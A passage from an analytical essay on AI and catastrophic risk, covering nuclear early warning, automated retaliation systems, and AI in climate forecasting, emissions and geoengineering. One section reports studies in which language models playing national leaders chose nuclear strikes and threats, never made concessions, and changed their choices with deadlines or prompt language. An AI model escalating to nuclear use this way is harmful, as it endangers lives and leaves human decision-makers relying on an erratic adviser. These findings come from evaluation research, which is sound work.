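Governments deserve credit for deliberately dismantling tens of thousands of warheads. But having fewer warheads makes a war less destructive without necessarily making it less likely. The countries still have almost as many deployed warheads as Xia and colleagues assumed in their worst case. China is also expanding its arsenal quickly, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

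It is harder to say whether skill has prevented nuclear war. People did learn from their mistakes. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and after the 1979 alarm the Americans built a centre for testing software away from the live system. In June 1980, however, a faulty computer chip at the same headquarters produced another false warning of an attack.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that safety measures had sometimes created new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly, so pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had started. An officer stopped them before they took off.

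Petrov said later that other officers on the rota, whose training was more purely military, might have reported an attack. If so, the outcome that night depended partly on who was on duty. The record of near misses is also subject to a selection effect, because we are looking back from a world in which none of them led to war. Every alarm met several checks and one of them always worked, which could be evidence of skill. But there have been too few serious cases to tell a system that fails once in a hundred crises from one that fails once in ten thousand.

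### AI for verification and warning

AI could help countries check one another's arsenals. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 new missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. Software could search such images of a whole continent every day, but the images would not show whether a silo contained a missile or how many warheads the missile carried. New START's inspectors could check the warheads on Russian missiles only because Russia let them in.

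Better verification would make some treaties possible that are now too risky to sign, but it can also be dangerous. Countries feel fairly safe because an enemy can't find all of their submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could find them, a first strike might look more attractive, and the weaker country would have a reason to launch early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons.

Early warning seems an obvious use for AI, since a good classifier might have distinguished sunlit clouds from missiles in 1983. But real attacks are so rare that even a system that seldom errs can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and that a warning system catches every attack but gives a false alarm once in ten years. Over 100,000 days it would give about 27 false alarms for every real one, so an officer who saw an alarm should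 be about 96 per cent sure that it was false. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, about one alarm in five would still be false. That would be a great improvement, but nobody could confirm by testing that a system gives only one false alarm in a thousand years. Developers also have no recordings of a real attack to train on, only simulations.

### Automated retaliation

Some strategists would go further and let a machine respond to an attack. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that fast and stealthy new missiles could leave an American president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They proposed an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses chosen in advance. An enemy could then gain nothing by killing the president first. Jack Shanahan, the general who then headed the Pentagon's AI centre,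 strongly favoured military AI but said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

The Soviet Union had built something similar, though it did not use AI. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
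3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military command.
4. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers gave the order, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch commands to the remaining missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, but the military rejected it. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely because a leader who knew the country could retaliate even after his death could wait when a warning was doubtful. This is a good argument, and it applies to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal if the system acts only after bombs have exploded. It doesn't apply if the system acts on a warning, as theirs might have to, because the machine would then be making the decision Petrov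 faced. Petrov had thought about why anyone would start a war with five missiles. A program could do the same only if its designers had foreseen the question or if it could reason about unfamiliar situations.

A controller is normally safer than a ruler because people can correct it, but it would lose most of that advantage during the few minutes of a retaliatory strike. People could switch the system off in peacetime, but they could not call back missiles it had launched.

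### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each simulation, the same model played all eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm did so in about 7 per cent. All of these models are now obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training was a large part of why the models rarely or never launched nuclear strikes.

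In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. A nuclear action also had a small chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that took it would know of the accident.

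At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Three games included an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini chose one of these deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached the other two because accidents made its already extreme choices worse. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

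GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches.

The game's rules make these results less alarming. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. The number of deaths did not affect who won or lost, so a model facing defeat at a deadline had little reason to hold back. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes the effects of deadline and scenario hard to separate. No people played the same game for comparison, and they might well have used nuclear weapons too.

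*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test with no winner, collecting about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

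Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested language models in a game in which launching always wins and the enemy can't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when it was already winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt.

All three of the 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, which appeared to reject violence, take gambles or favor nuclear war, depending on the study. The results don't show what it would do with real missiles, but they do show that its restraint depends heavily on how people describe the situation. That is a serious defect in a controller, because a real crisis would not exactly match any test. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer would need some way to demonstrate it.

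### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, The Korea Times reported. But none of the points Ozimek describes in the joint declaration concerns AI.

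The Lima statement set up no inspections, and inspectors would probably struggle to verify compliance, since a government could change the software after they left. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to decide may rely entirely on information from a machine, even though he gives the order.

Soldiers have already made this kind of mistake with simpler systems. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen.

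## What AI does for the environment, and what it costs

Most environmental uses of AI are far less dangerous than a missile battery, because a bad forecast or a missed gas leak does limited harm and people can correct it. Some also have years of results. These uses are therefore a good place to start testing the third premise, that AI could prevent collapse in time.

### Weather forecasts

A traditional weather forecast starts from measurements of the air and solves the equations of physics to calculate what happens next, a few minutes at a time. A learned forecast replaces most of those equations with patterns from past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called AIFS, which estimates the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. To forecast ten days, it repeats this step forty times, using its own estimates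 as input. According to ECMWF, most of the training used a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. During training, software compared each estimate with the weather that followed and adjusted the system to reduce the error.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes AIFS, which has been fully operational since February 2025. That July, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at once, so if 40 of them show a flood, one is likely. ECMWF (2025) reports that this version beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. It also runs more than ten times faster and uses about a thousand times less energy. An upgrade in May 2026 added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and the single-forecast version predicted both better than the physics-based system did, though ECMWF (2026) gives no overall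 figure for the gain.

The learned system still depends on the older one, because physics-based software turns raw measurements into the starting point for its forecasts. It also has a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, which probably hurts its forecasts of extreme rain. When Storm Hans hit the southern Alps in April 2025, up to 446 mm fell in a day. Both systems underestimated the peak, and ECMWF found that AIFS seemed to miss by more. This weakness matters in a warming world because the rarest storms do much of the damage. ECMWF runs both systems side by side.

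A forecast helps only if people act on it. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts based partly on AIFS to about 38 million farmers. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier trial in the state of Telangana, suggests that monsoon forecasts are useful. Farmers who learned that the rains would come late planted about a fifth less land and so risked less money. Such forecasts help people adapt to climate change but don't slow it.

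### Leaks, forests and fishing boats

Methane warms the planet much more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down in about a decade, so stopping leaks slows warming quickly. The gas absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so satellites that measure those wavelengths can detect large plumes. Bare rock and other surfaces can look similar, and there are too many images for people to search. UNEP uses AI to pick out likely plumes and analysts check them. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System then notifies the government and the company concerned.

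Baker, in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, reports that the system has helped to stop 41 very large leaks in 11 countries. Those leaks had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, equivalent to 33.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) compares this to the yearly emissions of almost 24 million petrol cars. That would be about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, three times Baker's figure, perhaps because UNEP counted methane's warming over 20 years instead of the usual 100. Even the larger figure is only about 0.2 per cent of the greenhouse gases the world emits in a year.

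Getting the leaks repaired is now harder than finding them. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025) reports that UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts by October 2025, and that the share receiving a response had risen in a year from 1 per cent to 12 per cent, though a response may be only a reply to a message. Slides from CEOS (2026), a committee of space agencies, list 6,164 reported plumes and just over 30 repaired sources by February 2026. One faulty site can produce many plumes, so the share of sites repaired is higher than the ratio of those two figures.

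Forest alerts also depend on what people do with them. *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette and colleagues, 2021) studied free alerts from software that compares each new satellite image with older ones. Where people had signed up for the alerts, the chance of deforestation fell by 18 per cent in Africa, but the study found no effect in South America or Asia. In an experiment in the Peruvian Amazon, Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) gave randomly chosen indigenous communities alerts, along with training and pay for their own monitors. These communities lost about half as much forest in the first year as they otherwise would have, though the effect was weaker in the second. The result is consistent with Ostrom's view that it helps to have monitors who belong to the community.

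AI can find fishing vessels that are missing from public tracking data. Large fishing vessels usually carry a transponder that broadcasts their position, but a captain can switch it off. For *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues trained a system to spot ships in satellite radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, and compared the results with the broadcasts. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many of them were fishing legally, since not every country requires a transponder. A coastguard can use the map to decide where to look, but the map is of little use to a country without patrol boats.

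### Power grids and buildings

A power line sags as it heats up, so it can carry less current on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one. Operators who don't know the exact conditions assume bad ones and leave capacity unused. Software can use sensors and local weather forecasts to estimate the true limit hour by hour. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) argues that AI could free a huge amount of capacity this way without new lines. The agency's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that operators could gain 175 gigawatts.

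DeepMind said in 2019 that its forecasts had raised the value of Google's wind power by about 20 per cent. The forecasts let Google promise deliveries a day ahead, which made the electricity worth more but did not increase the amount generated. The 20 per cent gain was measured against making no promises at all.

Cooling is better tested. DeepMind built a controller that reads the sensors in Google's data centres every few minutes and adjusts the cooling fans and pumps, within limits that the operators set and can override. The company reported energy savings of about 30 per cent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's researchers used a similar method to save 9 per cent in one ordinary commercial building and 13 per cent in another. The IEA's figure for heating and cooling in general is about 10 per cent, and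 it applies only to buildings that already have an electronic management system.

### New materials and fusion

Better batteries and solar cells need better materials, and there are more possible crystals than anyone could make. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), a DeepMind team described GNoME, which works roughly as follows:

1. Software invents candidate crystals, often by swapping one element for another in a known one.
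2. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate. Low energy suggests that the crystal will not break down into other compounds.
3. A slower physics calculation checks the best candidates.
4. The network learns from those results, and the cycle repeats.

The team announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 should be stable. On the same day, a group at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, using predictions that included GNoME's.

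Chemists soon disputed both claims. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri looked through GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) re-examined the robot's 41 products and concluded that none was a new material. One common error was that the software gave each metal its own fixed position, while in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random. This made known compounds look new. The Berkeley group defended the laboratory as proof that a robot could plan and carry out syntheses, which is fair but a smaller claim than the original.

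*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) still cites the larger figure, GNoME's 2 million structures, as evidence of what AI can do for clean energy, and does not mention the criticism.

AI has helped control real fusion machines. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a gas of charged particles at over 100 million degrees, and the gas can lose its shape within milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a system by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used it to control all 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak and hold the gas in several shapes. Seo and colleagues (2024) used AI on an American tokamak to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Engineers still need walls that survive the radiation and a way to breed fuel, and no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

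Technologies such as air conditioning, lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market, according to the IEA. AI would mainly speed up the search that leads to an invention, before those decades begin. Much of that search remains, since researchers have made fewer than 0.01 per cent of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that may lead to cheaper solar cells.

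### How much AI could cut emissions

The two best-known estimates of how much AI could cut emissions are for 2035. The IEA's *AI and climate change* finds that existing uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that broad use of AI could save about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. The estimate assumes that companies overcome most barriers, such as missing data and a lack of skilled staff. The IEA adds that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure this and that the real effect could be marginal.

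Stern and colleagues arrive at a much larger figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, from only three sectors:

| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gets up to 20% more power from the same wind and solar capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and, in the high case, as cheap as the real thing | 0.9–3.0 |
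| Cars and other light vehicles | Gets people to share rides and makes electric cars cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate how fast people would adopt each product, the team rated its price, its appeal and how easy it is to get, then read the result off a curve based on how similar technologies had spread. Small changes in the ratings can therefore change the result a lot. In the high case, more than half of the saving comes from meat substitutes and other alternative proteins taking 27 to 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. That is a bold assumption, because American sales of plant-based meat have been falling since 2021. The electricity figure is also generous, because software can mainly reduce the wind and solar power that grids waste. Most large grids now waste less than a tenth of it, though that share will grow as they add more. The underlying data are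 not public.

Countries' pledges for 2035 would leave emissions 18 to 20 billion tonnes above UNEP's most ambitious pathway. The IEA's estimated saving from AI would close about 7 or 8 per cent of that gap, and Stern's between 16 and 30 per cent. Few single policies promise as much, but today's AI, used as a tool, could not prevent dangerous warming by itself even if the optimists are right. The third premise depends on breakthroughs, which neither estimate includes.

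### Electricity and emissions

AI runs mostly in data centres, which also handle email, video, banking and other online services. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Use by centres built for AI grew by 50 per cent. The agency first projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). It now projects 950, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

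Data centres used roughly 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. At the same emissions per terawatt-hour, the 485 terawatt-hours used in 2025 would have caused about 210 million tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The 950 terawatt-hours projected for 2030 would cause about 410 million tonnes, but grids are getting cleaner, and the IEA expects only about 350 million in 2035. An IEA article in RiEnergia gives a figure of 500 million if AI spreads quickly. Stern and colleagues allow for 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes and still find that AI would save more emissions than it causes.

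The IEA's range could be too low. American developers who can't get a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants, and the agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of this capacity may be powering data centres by 2030. The figures also leave out backup generators and chip manufacturing. Even so, AI's direct emissions are small for now compared with those of cars or cement, and what people do with AI probably matters more for the climate.

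### When savings lead to more use

In 1865 the economist William Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose AI plans better routes for delivery vans and cuts the fuel per parcel by 10 per cent. If cheaper delivery leads people to order 5 per cent more parcels, total fuel use still falls by about 5.5 per cent, but if they order 15 per cent more, it rises by 3.5 per cent.

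The effect can also be indirect, as when a family saves money on fuel and spends it on a flight, or economy-wide, if AI makes people richer and they consume more. Neither Stern's estimate nor the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes accounts for any of this, although the IEA warns that self-driving cars, for example, could draw passengers away from buses and trains.

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But AI's energy consumption keeps rising because people have moved on to making videos and using agents for long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

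An economy-wide rebound in energy use could cancel the savings from AI, according to the IEA's newest figures. The agency estimates that known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopt them widely, but that the economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in the same year. It stresses that energy policy will matter much more than either effect.

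Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, tried to combine all these effects in one calculation. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and ran it to 2100 under its default assumption of weak climate policies.

| | Growth in income per person around 2100 | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
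| Without AI | 1.8% a year | 61.8 | – |
| AI matters as much as earlier computing did | 2.1% a year | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
| AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution | 4.1% a year | 111.1 | 0.8°C |

In both cases, AI's direct uses cut emissions, but economic growth and computing raised them by more. To prevent a net increase, those uses would have to make the whole economy 28 per cent less carbon-intensive in the milder case and 90 per cent less in the extreme one. The extra climate damage would cancel about a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic benefits, or less than 4 per cent with the model's optimal carbon tax.

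The study is a preprint, and its baseline is pessimistic, with about 3.4°C of warming without AI, compared with the 2.8°C UNEP expects under current policies. The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent AI making a particular technology cheaper, which is Hassabis's main hope. Its most reliable result is that a carbon tax can allow the growth while preventing most of the damage, and that AI may make things worse without one.

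### Oil, gas and other systemic risks

Oil and gas companies adopted AI early and use it to interpret underground surveys, simulate reservoirs and decide where to drill. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for a German computing society, a petroleum engineer recalls that India's state oil company drilled three wells where AI had suggested, and all three produced. AI also helps the industry find its methane leaks, but both experts interviewed thought extraction was the main use.

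Emissions from the extra oil that AI helps produce could easily exceed those from the computers. The world produces about 100 million barrels of oil a day, and burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI raised output by 1 per cent, the extra oil would add about 160 million tonnes a year, close to what all data centres emitted in 2024. Some of it would displace other oil, so the net increase would be smaller. Nobody has measured how much oil AI has added, and technology companies don't count emissions from their customers' oil as their own.

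Schön and colleagues call such effects systemic because they come from the way AI changes other industries and not from its own use of power and water. Besides rebound effects, they are most concerned about three:

- Lock-in. AI makes old fields profitable for longer, and a gas plant built for a data centre will want customers for decades.
- Narrow goals. A recycling firm that tells its sorting robots to maximise speed will get less pure plastic, which is harder to reuse.
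- Shared failures. If farms everywhere rely on the same few models, one error or one act of sabotage could damage many harvests at once.

The last of these deserves particular attention because a food crisis would begin with failures in several farming regions at once. The assessment can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is, because it rests on a literature review and six interviews, two for each industry. It presents the interviews as illustrations, not evidence. It recommends that developers assess such risks before releasing a large model and that independent auditors check the results.

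### Solutions that wait on politics

Many critics think another tool is beside the point, since people already have cheap solutions and don't use them. Methane leaks are evidence for this view. Plugging a leak often pays for itself, because the company can sell the gas. "We have the data we need to stop methane leaks," said Michael Bloomberg, a UN climate envoy, in a UNEP statement. Most leak alerts still go unanswered, for lack of a regulator who will fine the owner or an official whose job is to reply. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Oman and Yemen have answered every alert, according to the CEOS slides, so an effective response doesn't require great wealth or an unusual kind of government.

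The objection is weaker where no cheap solution exists, as with jet fuel and much of cement and steel production. It also depends on the price of clean technology staying fixed. AI could make some clean technologies cheaper, and governments that won't pay a lot for them may be willing to pay a little.

### Hope as a reason to wait

Schmidt's bet on AI also worries people because a promised rescue makes it easier to put off emissions cuts now. In his answer to Schmidt, Marcus pointed out that the benefits were almost all promises, while the power stations were already being reopened. He suggested moving money from chatbots and video generators to specialised systems, and quoted the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that language models "are not the AI we need to address climate change".

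The evidence so far mostly supports Dietterich's view. AIFS, the methane detector and the cooling controllers are all specialised systems, and AIFS uses much less energy than the software it competes with. Language models may yet justify their electricity use by helping scientists, but the world would still have all three of those systems if language models had been restricted.

The worry that AI will delay emissions cuts has some historical basis. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), McLaren and Markusson traced climate policy since 1992 and argued that each new set of targets relied on a new technological promise, such as nuclear power, then carbon capture, then machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most of those promises fell short, and each made it easier to delay. Delay matters because carbon dioxide accumulates.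 Suppose hope in AI led governments to postpone a cut of 5 billion tonnes a year for five years. The IEA's projected savings would take about 18 years to offset the extra 25 billion tonnes. But no study has shown that AI has had this effect, and governments were missing their climate goals long before anyone suggested that AI would meet them.

In *AI in This World and the Next*, Anderson (2025), a historian at Ohio State University, argues that no technology can rescue a society organised around endless growth. He thinks many earlier peoples lasted for centuries because they saw themselves as answerable to the living things around them. Modern people, in his view, treat a forest as a stock of timber, and current forms of AI help them use it up more efficiently. He accepts that modified forms of AI could help people move to a better way of life, but not that AI could save them by itself.

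Anderson's point about growth is good, and the rebound effect is its economic version. His history is less convincing. Peoples who ruined their land tended not to last, so a list of the peoples who lasted will make the past look wiser than it was. Ancient Athens, whose harvest goddess he uses to show how differently people once saw nature, did not take good care of its land. Plato compared the bare hills around the city to the skeleton of a sick man. Practices that fed a few million people also might not feed eight billion.

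### How cheap solar power changed politics

The best reply to all these critics is that technology and politics affect each other. According to the IEA, solar panels produced about 30 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010 and about 2,000 in 2024. As they spread, they changed what voters and companies wanted. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling et al., 2015) argues that support for clean industries creates firms and workers who benefit from further climate policy and lobby for it.

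Most Texas politicians champion oil and gas, but the state has become one of the largest producers of solar power in the United States. In 2025 its senate passed three bills that would have held back wind and solar projects. Business groups and landowners who earn rent from the projects objected, and none of the bills passed the lower house. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024 without a treaty requiring it, mainly because families and factories were tired of expensive, unreliable grid power.

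Low prices don't always win political support for clean energy. In 2025, the US Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar, even though many wind and solar projects were in districts whose representatives voted for the cut. Cheaper technology doesn't always help the climate either. Between 2010 and 2024, unconventional oil and gas, much of it from fracking, rose from 10 to 25 per cent of the world's oil and gas supply, and it too created jobs, rents and lobbyists. AI could strengthen either side, depending on which industries pay to use it. So far, only about 1 per cent of energy patents mention AI, and the share is much the same for fossil fuels as for clean energy.

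## Whether the Earth system can be steered

AI used as a tool could close only part of the gap between countries' climate pledges and what is needed. Someone who accepts the third premise might answer that AI could do much more as a controller, continuously measuring the planet and adjusting it the way a thermostat adjusts the temperature of a house.

Anyone who wants to control something has to measure it, predict how it will respond, act on it strongly and quickly enough, and survive their own mistakes. A person taking a shower can do all four: she feels the water, knows which way to turn the tap, has enough hot water, and can step back if it scalds her. If the pipe is long, the water temperature changes late, and an impatient person turns the tap too far. The Earth responds far more slowly, because the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust to a change at the surface, and people cannot escape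 the climate if they make a mistake.

### What control theory proves

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety. Suppose a greenhouse faces nine kinds of weather, each of which would produce a different temperature inside at any one vent setting. A gardener with only three settings can't reduce the possible temperatures to fewer than three (9/3). To keep the temperature the same in all nine kinds of weather, she needs at least nine settings. In general, a regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances of this kind leaves at least *D*/*R* possible outcomes.

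The law's limit depends on how many different actions a regulator can take, not on its intelligence, so a superintelligence with three vent settings is under the same limit as the gardener. The law therefore doesn't show that only a superintelligence could manage a planet. A regulator also needs to counter only the disturbances that affect whatever it is trying to hold steady, so a controller of average temperature can ignore most of what happens on Earth. But having enough responses doesn't ensure that the regulator picks the right one.

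The other well-known result is the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The theorem is narrower than the title. It covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, and it proves little more than that such a regulator always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. A household thermostat that switches the heating on below 19°C and off above it is a "model" in this sense.

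Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that the original theorem's proof allows good regulators that are more complicated and are not models. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, and nobody has that knowledge of the Earth. Virgo and colleagues proved a version that covers every good regulator, but the "model" in it is an outside observer's interpretation and may be trivial. None of these results shows that a controller of the Earth would need a detailed simulation of it, or that having one would be enough.

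### Sensing the planet and governing it

Some writers suggest that a whole planet could become intelligent. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as "the acquisition and application of collective knowledge, operating at a planetary scale" and built into how the planet's systems work. They think today's Earth has an "immature technosphere", meaning technology is powerful enough to change the planet but nobody is directing the change. In a mature technosphere, a civilisation would deliberately keep its activities within limits the planet can sustain. They count the ozone treaty as an early and incomplete example of this.

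Frank and colleagues mention AI only in passing and do not argue for an AI ruler. They think planetary intelligence needs no central authority, and that rule by a benevolent dictator would arguably not count as planetary intelligence, because the control would be local. They describe an end state and offer no evidence that any civilisation has reached it.

In *Planetary Sapience*, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton describes satellites, cables and computers as a "smart exoskeleton" that the Earth has recently grown, and calls the knowledge of climate change an achievement of planetary-scale computation. He has a point, since nobody could measure the world's average temperature from one place. He also calls for the deliberate "terraforming" of the Earth, including geoengineering, automation and new "governing intelligences". Gardels, in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, supports much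 of this but fears that it could become a system for managing nature instead of living as part of nature.

Governing the Earth system is much harder than sensing it, more so than Bratton's essay suggests. UNEP's satellite system can detect a methane leak without anyone's permission, but somebody has to agree to stop the leak, and most of the system's alerts go unanswered.

### A thermostat for sunlight

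Solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, is the clearest case for a controller because the effect is strong and temperature is easy to measure. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur dioxide formed a haze of tiny droplets in the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Aircraft could produce a similar haze on purpose.

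In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (2017), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues tested a controller in a detailed climate model from 2020 to 2099. They assumed very high emissions, which would otherwise have warmed the world by nearly 5°C. The controller could inject sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south, and had to hold three measures of temperature at their 2020 values:

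| Target | What carbon dioxide does to it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature of the world | Raises it | 0.19°C |
| Contrast between the hemispheres | Warms the north faster | 0.06°C |
| Contrast between the equator and the poles | Warms the poles faster | 0.04°C |

Earlier simulations mostly placed the injections at the equator, which can overcool the northern hemisphere, shift rainfall and leave the poles too warm. The two extra targets were meant to prevent these problems.

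Once every simulated year, the controller forecast how much haze was needed and then corrected that forecast. The world was warming by about 0.06°C a year, and each unit of haze, measured by how much light it blocks, would cool it by about 5.3°C, so the forecast amount rose by 0.011 units a year. The correction was 0.028 times the latest error plus 0.028 times the sum of all errors so far.

Suppose the first year ends 0.2°C too warm. Both the latest error and the sum are 0.2, so the correction is 0.0112 units. If the second year is 0.1°C too warm, the sum is 0.3 and the correction is again 0.0112. If the third year is exactly on target, the correction falls only to 0.0084, because the sum still includes the earlier errors. Including them lets the controller make up for a forecast that is wrong year after year. Similar rules handled the other two targets.

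The forecast was wrong because Kravitz and colleagues had based it on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much. As a result, they greatly overestimated how much sulphur they would need in the south, but the yearly corrections compensated for the error. A controller can evidently work with a poor model if it has good measurements and time to adjust.

The controller also worked without AI, using three short equations. Kravitz and colleagues think that regional or seasonal targets might need more advanced methods, which AI could help with. The bigger uncertainty is whether the real atmosphere would behave like the simulated one. They had not tried the controller in a second climate model. Their model reproduces the Pinatubo haze well, but by 2099 in the simulation, the controller was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about three times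 what Pinatubo released, and the haze was two and a half times as thick as Pinatubo's was at its peak. They doubt that anyone could validate a model for injections that large before making them.

### What the thermostat leaves uncontrolled

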